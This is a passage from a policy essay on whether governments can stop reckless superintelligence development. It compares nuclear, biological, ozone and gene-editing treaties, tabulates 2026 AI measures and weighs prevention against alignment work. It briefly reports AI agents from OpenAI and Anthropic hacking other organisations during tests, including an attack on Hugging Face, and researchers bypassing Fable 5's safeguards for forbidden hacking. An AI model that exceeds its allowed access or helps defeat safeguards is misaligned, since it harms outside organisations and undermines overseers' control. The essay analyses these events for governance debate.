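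Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is part of the reason there are so few, along with American security guarantees and the difficulty of making bomb material.

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they account for enriched uranium. But the nuclear treaty had decades to work because the uranium needed for a bomb didn't fall every year, as it does in Toner's imaginary world. The treaty could also fail a few times without disaster, since nuclear powers have so far deterred each other. If a single superintelligence could defeat everyone else, an AI treaty that let nine countries build one, as many as now have nuclear weapons, would be a failure.

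The Biological Weapons Convention took much less time. Britain proposed a treaty in 1968, and countries signed it in 1972, partly because the United States had already given up its own biological weapons programme and partly because the negotiators left out inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

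Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet germ-weapons programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had really stopped theirs. Amadori fears that the parties to an AI agreement without reliable monitoring would distrust each other in the same way. A germ-weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, so the precedent is most discouraging for parts of AI development that also look like ordinary work, such as research into better algorithms. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is much easier to find.

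The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments argued for a decade before signing a general agreement to cooperate in March 1985. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. With alarming evidence and a diplomatic framework already in place, countries took only 28 more months to sign binding limits, in September 1987.

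The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, since they cut CFC production only by half. But members could tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered without every country ratifying the change, and within five years they had agreed to an almost complete phase-out in rich countries. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. When illegal production in eastern China raised emissions in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in the air and China cracked down.

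Two differences weaken the comparison with AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a government that gives up superintelligence gives up a possible military advantage that may have no substitute. Training a model also leaves nothing in the atmosphere for other countries to measure. The method of agreeing on a modest rule early, with a quick way to tighten it, carries over best.

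Inherited gene editing shows that governments can ban a technology before it works. A European convention banned it in 1997, 15 years before scientists developed CRISPR, the tool that made editing cheap and precise. Some European countries never joined, and no worldwide treaty followed. In 2015, leading scientists called on researchers everywhere not to make edited babies. He Jiankui did so anyway in China, using forged ethics documents, and announced the birth of twins in November 2018. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made the practice a specific crime in 2021.

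Most scientists have refrained from creating gene-edited babies, and He Jiankui, who did create them, harmed at most a few children. But few scientists stood to gain much by going ahead, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. AI developers, by contrast, stand to make enormous profits. He Jiankui also told the world what he had done, which a government building a superintelligence in secret would not do.

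None of the four rules prevented every violation, but all were still useful because the violations were survivable. For AI, this supports rules against misuse more than it supports confidence in a permanent ban on superintelligence. The precedents do show that governments sometimes restrain a technology that offers power or profit.

### What the measures of 2026 could stop

Governments took many measures on AI in 2026, but many of them had no legal force. A measure can stop a system from being built, stop its release, or only require its developer to disclose information. The table sorts the main measures by the most each could do in early December.

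| Measure | Status | The most it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed, with little chance of passing soon | Stop a system from being built |
| American export-control order against Anthropic | In force from 12 June, lifted by 1 July | Stop release, and withdraw a released model |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August | Stop release in the EU, and impose fines |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | Require disclosure, and later audits in Illinois |
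| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, and being rewritten | Require disclosure and audits |
| Executive order of 2 June | In force, but voluntary for developers | Delay release, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord of 29 September | Signed, with no legal force | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| Trump–Xi agreements | An incident channel agreed, "joint guardrails" promised | Share information about incidents |

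The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the only proposal here that would forbid development. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad, which is at least a response to the objection that developers would simply move.

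The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. But bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in January must be reintroduced, and President Trump could veto a new version. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, and many Democrats would probably oppose a ban too.

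The binding American rules that come closest to limiting AI development are restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and even these have been uneven. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its shipments. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding tighter limits to the annual defence bill.

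On 12 June, the Commerce Department took the most forceful action of the year when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it for forbidden hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed.

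The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds. The Commerce Department had also advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the government lifted the controls after 19 days in return for promises from Anthropic, including one to coordinate with the government on future models.

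The order did not forbid Anthropic to train models. But Mayer Brown warns that, read broadly, it might require a company to get a licence for foreign employees to develop or maintain AI systems, even inside the United States. By enforcing this reading, a government could considerably slow development at a laboratory with many foreign researchers, without any new law.

OpenAI soon came under similar pressure. According to risk analysts at RANE (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, though it didn't think this should become the long-term default. The restriction lasted two weeks.

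The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, or fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales. It has not yet used these powers against OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents hacked other organisations during tests. It asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A formal investigation could begin in December or January, about half a year after the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses that argument, European law will barely apply to the stage of development where the attack happened.

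China's government also decides which AI products its citizens can use, as the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, points out. So the governments of both leading AI countries have shown that they can keep a model from the public.

**Requiring disclosure.** Amodei counts the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency legislation. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and a year later he signed the disclosure law.

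The FRONTIER Act would do something similar nationwide. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws remain in force. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

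The June executive order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners get them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the White House postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), states that it does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing models.

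In practice, the order may bind companies more than this suggests, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. The government reportedly finished it in August and kept it secret. In October, Conner still could not say which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

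In the White House accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

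The talks between Trump and Xi Jinping have produced even less that anyone could enforce. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the meeting as having no major breakthroughs. After they met again in November, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what the guardrails would be, when they would come or how they would apply. The two leaders also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

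### Fast orders and missing rules

An optimist can point out that governments acted within weeks once something frightened them. Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the Trump administration took two of the world's most capable models offline. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Trump's position on international rules also changed quickly. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that in September he told the United Nations he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, in the same week that 22 other countries declared that AI must stay under human control. Two months later, he promised guardrails with Xi.

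A pessimist can answer that almost no binding rules restrain development. Throughout the 19-day shutdown, Anthropic remained free to train its next model. The only American measure that would stop a company from building a superintelligence is a bill that will soon lapse. The US government responded to the attack on Hugging Face mainly with an accord that relies on companies to police themselves, even though the attack was a much more serious failure than the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

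The pessimist describes December 2026 better. But the optimist is right that law doesn't have to take years, at least when an official already has some legal power and the target is a well-known company with a product on sale. That disproves the simplest version of the speed objection. The American government could have ordered a company to stop a training run about as quickly as it ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, if it had the legal power and wanted to use it.

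Both are big conditions. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. The June order against Anthropic avoided this problem by stretching export law, and the government withdrew it before a court had to decide whether that was legal. The order may also be a poor guide to how the government would treat a company it liked. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military uses of AI, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order was partly an attempt to hurt the company.

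Fast orders also depend on somebody noticing the danger. The power to shut a system down in 90 minutes would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI noticed it only after it was over. New York's 72-hour deadline for reports is longer than the attack lasted, and California's is much longer. Disclosure laws can help governments learn from a failure that everyone survives, but to stop a system that might cause an irreversible failure, officials need to know about the system while the developer is still training or testing it.

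An emergency order can also easily be a mistake, as the cybersecurity leaders thought this one was. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but wants published thresholds, deadlines and clear results. Otherwise, approval may depend on a company's relationship with the White House. The government can publish the rules and still keep its testing secret. For decades, export rules for encryption and computer hardware set public thresholds while the government kept its methods secret.

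The best answer to Treebeard is therefore to do the slow work of legislating once, in advance. Congress could pass a law that gives an agency the power to stop dangerous training runs, describes the evidence it needs, and lets it change technical thresholds without a new vote. The agency could then act in days. The Montreal Protocol's members built in a similar mechanism, and aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft soon after a crash because they already have this kind of power. Congress could still take years to pass such a law, and an agency with that much discretion could abuse it. But the Atlantic Council is right that a future president can undo executive measures as easily as the current one made them, so a lasting rule has to come from Congress.

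An international agreement would take longer. Trump and Xi have not settled what their guardrails will cover, and a treaty in the United States normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention took almost four years, even though it did not provide for inspections. Two leaders could agree on a narrow deal much faster, especially after an accident, but it would be only as reliable as the monitoring of compliance.

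### From "hard" to "not necessary"

Stopping reckless developers may be necessary even if governments won't do it, though people sometimes infer otherwise. If only a dam can save a village, and the village can't afford one, the village will flood. Likewise, if stopping reckless developers is both necessary and impossible, the danger is very great.

Stopping reckless developers may be necessary for safety even if it can't be done. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so it would then make no sense to demand prevention or spend money on it, but the danger would be as large as before. To show that prevention isn't necessary, someone has to show that another approach would work, for example that aligned AI can defend the world against reckless developers or that society can survive what they build.

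Whether a law would come too late is also a matter of probability. Suppose a law will take four years to come into force, and the first dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten. The law then has a 60% chance of coming in time. If the system is instead equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, the chance falls to 20%. Someone could call the law useless only if they were sure the system would arrive within four years, and even then a partial measure might come sooner or delay the system.

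The political odds of a ban can also change quickly. In early 1985 a ban on CFCs looked unlikely, but within three years countries had signed binding limits. An AI accident could change the politics as the discovery of the ozone hole did, if people survived it. Governments would then need a draft law, trained inspectors and a way to verify an agreement, and somebody would have to prepare these while a ban still looked hopeless. This is a reason to work on prevention before it is popular, though the alarming event may come too late or not at all.

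### Whether to work on alignment instead

A more careful version of the objection is that prevention might be necessary, but its difficulty is a reason to put effort into alignment. Whether this is right depends on how prevention and alignment are related.

Let P be the chance that prevention succeeds and A the chance that alignment does, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent. If the world is safe only when both succeed, the chance of safety is

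P × A

If either is enough without the other, the chance is

1 − (1 − P)(1 − A)

Suppose prevention looks nearly hopeless, with P at 5%, and A is 50%. The table shows how much safer the world becomes when either chance rises by one percentage point.

| What safety requires | Gain from one more point of prevention | Gain from one more point of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
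| Either | 0.5 points | 0.95 points |

If safety requires both alignment and prevention, each extra point of prevention is worth ten times as much as an extra point of alignment, because prevention is so unlikely. That is a reason to work on prevention, unless gaining a point of it also takes more than ten times as much effort. If either is enough, the difficulty of prevention favours working on alignment. So people who shift their effort to alignment because they think politics is hopeless are usually assuming that alignment can protect the world without help from politics. Amadori and Barten would deny that it can, and the evidence on whether defence can beat attack doesn't settle the question.

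The cost of each point matters, but nobody has measured it well. Prevention may be so expensive that even the tenfold difference isn't enough. But far fewer people have tried to design a workable AI treaty than have tried to align AI, so cheap progress may still be available. A small team can draft a treaty or a bill, but only a government can bring it into force, and money spent on drafting may achieve little if that never happens.

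Alignment research can also come too late. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so alignment research isn't obviously faster than government action. But researchers can start without anyone's permission, and a company can adopt a good method the same week, whereas a treaty has no effect until several governments agree to it.

The objection that governments act too slowly is strongest against plans that depend on one perfect law or treaty. It is a weak reason to give up on smaller measures, such as a power to halt a training run or a working incident channel with China, which governments could have within a year or two if they wanted them. These measures would not stop every reckless developer, but governments would have to improvise less when they next issue an emergency order.
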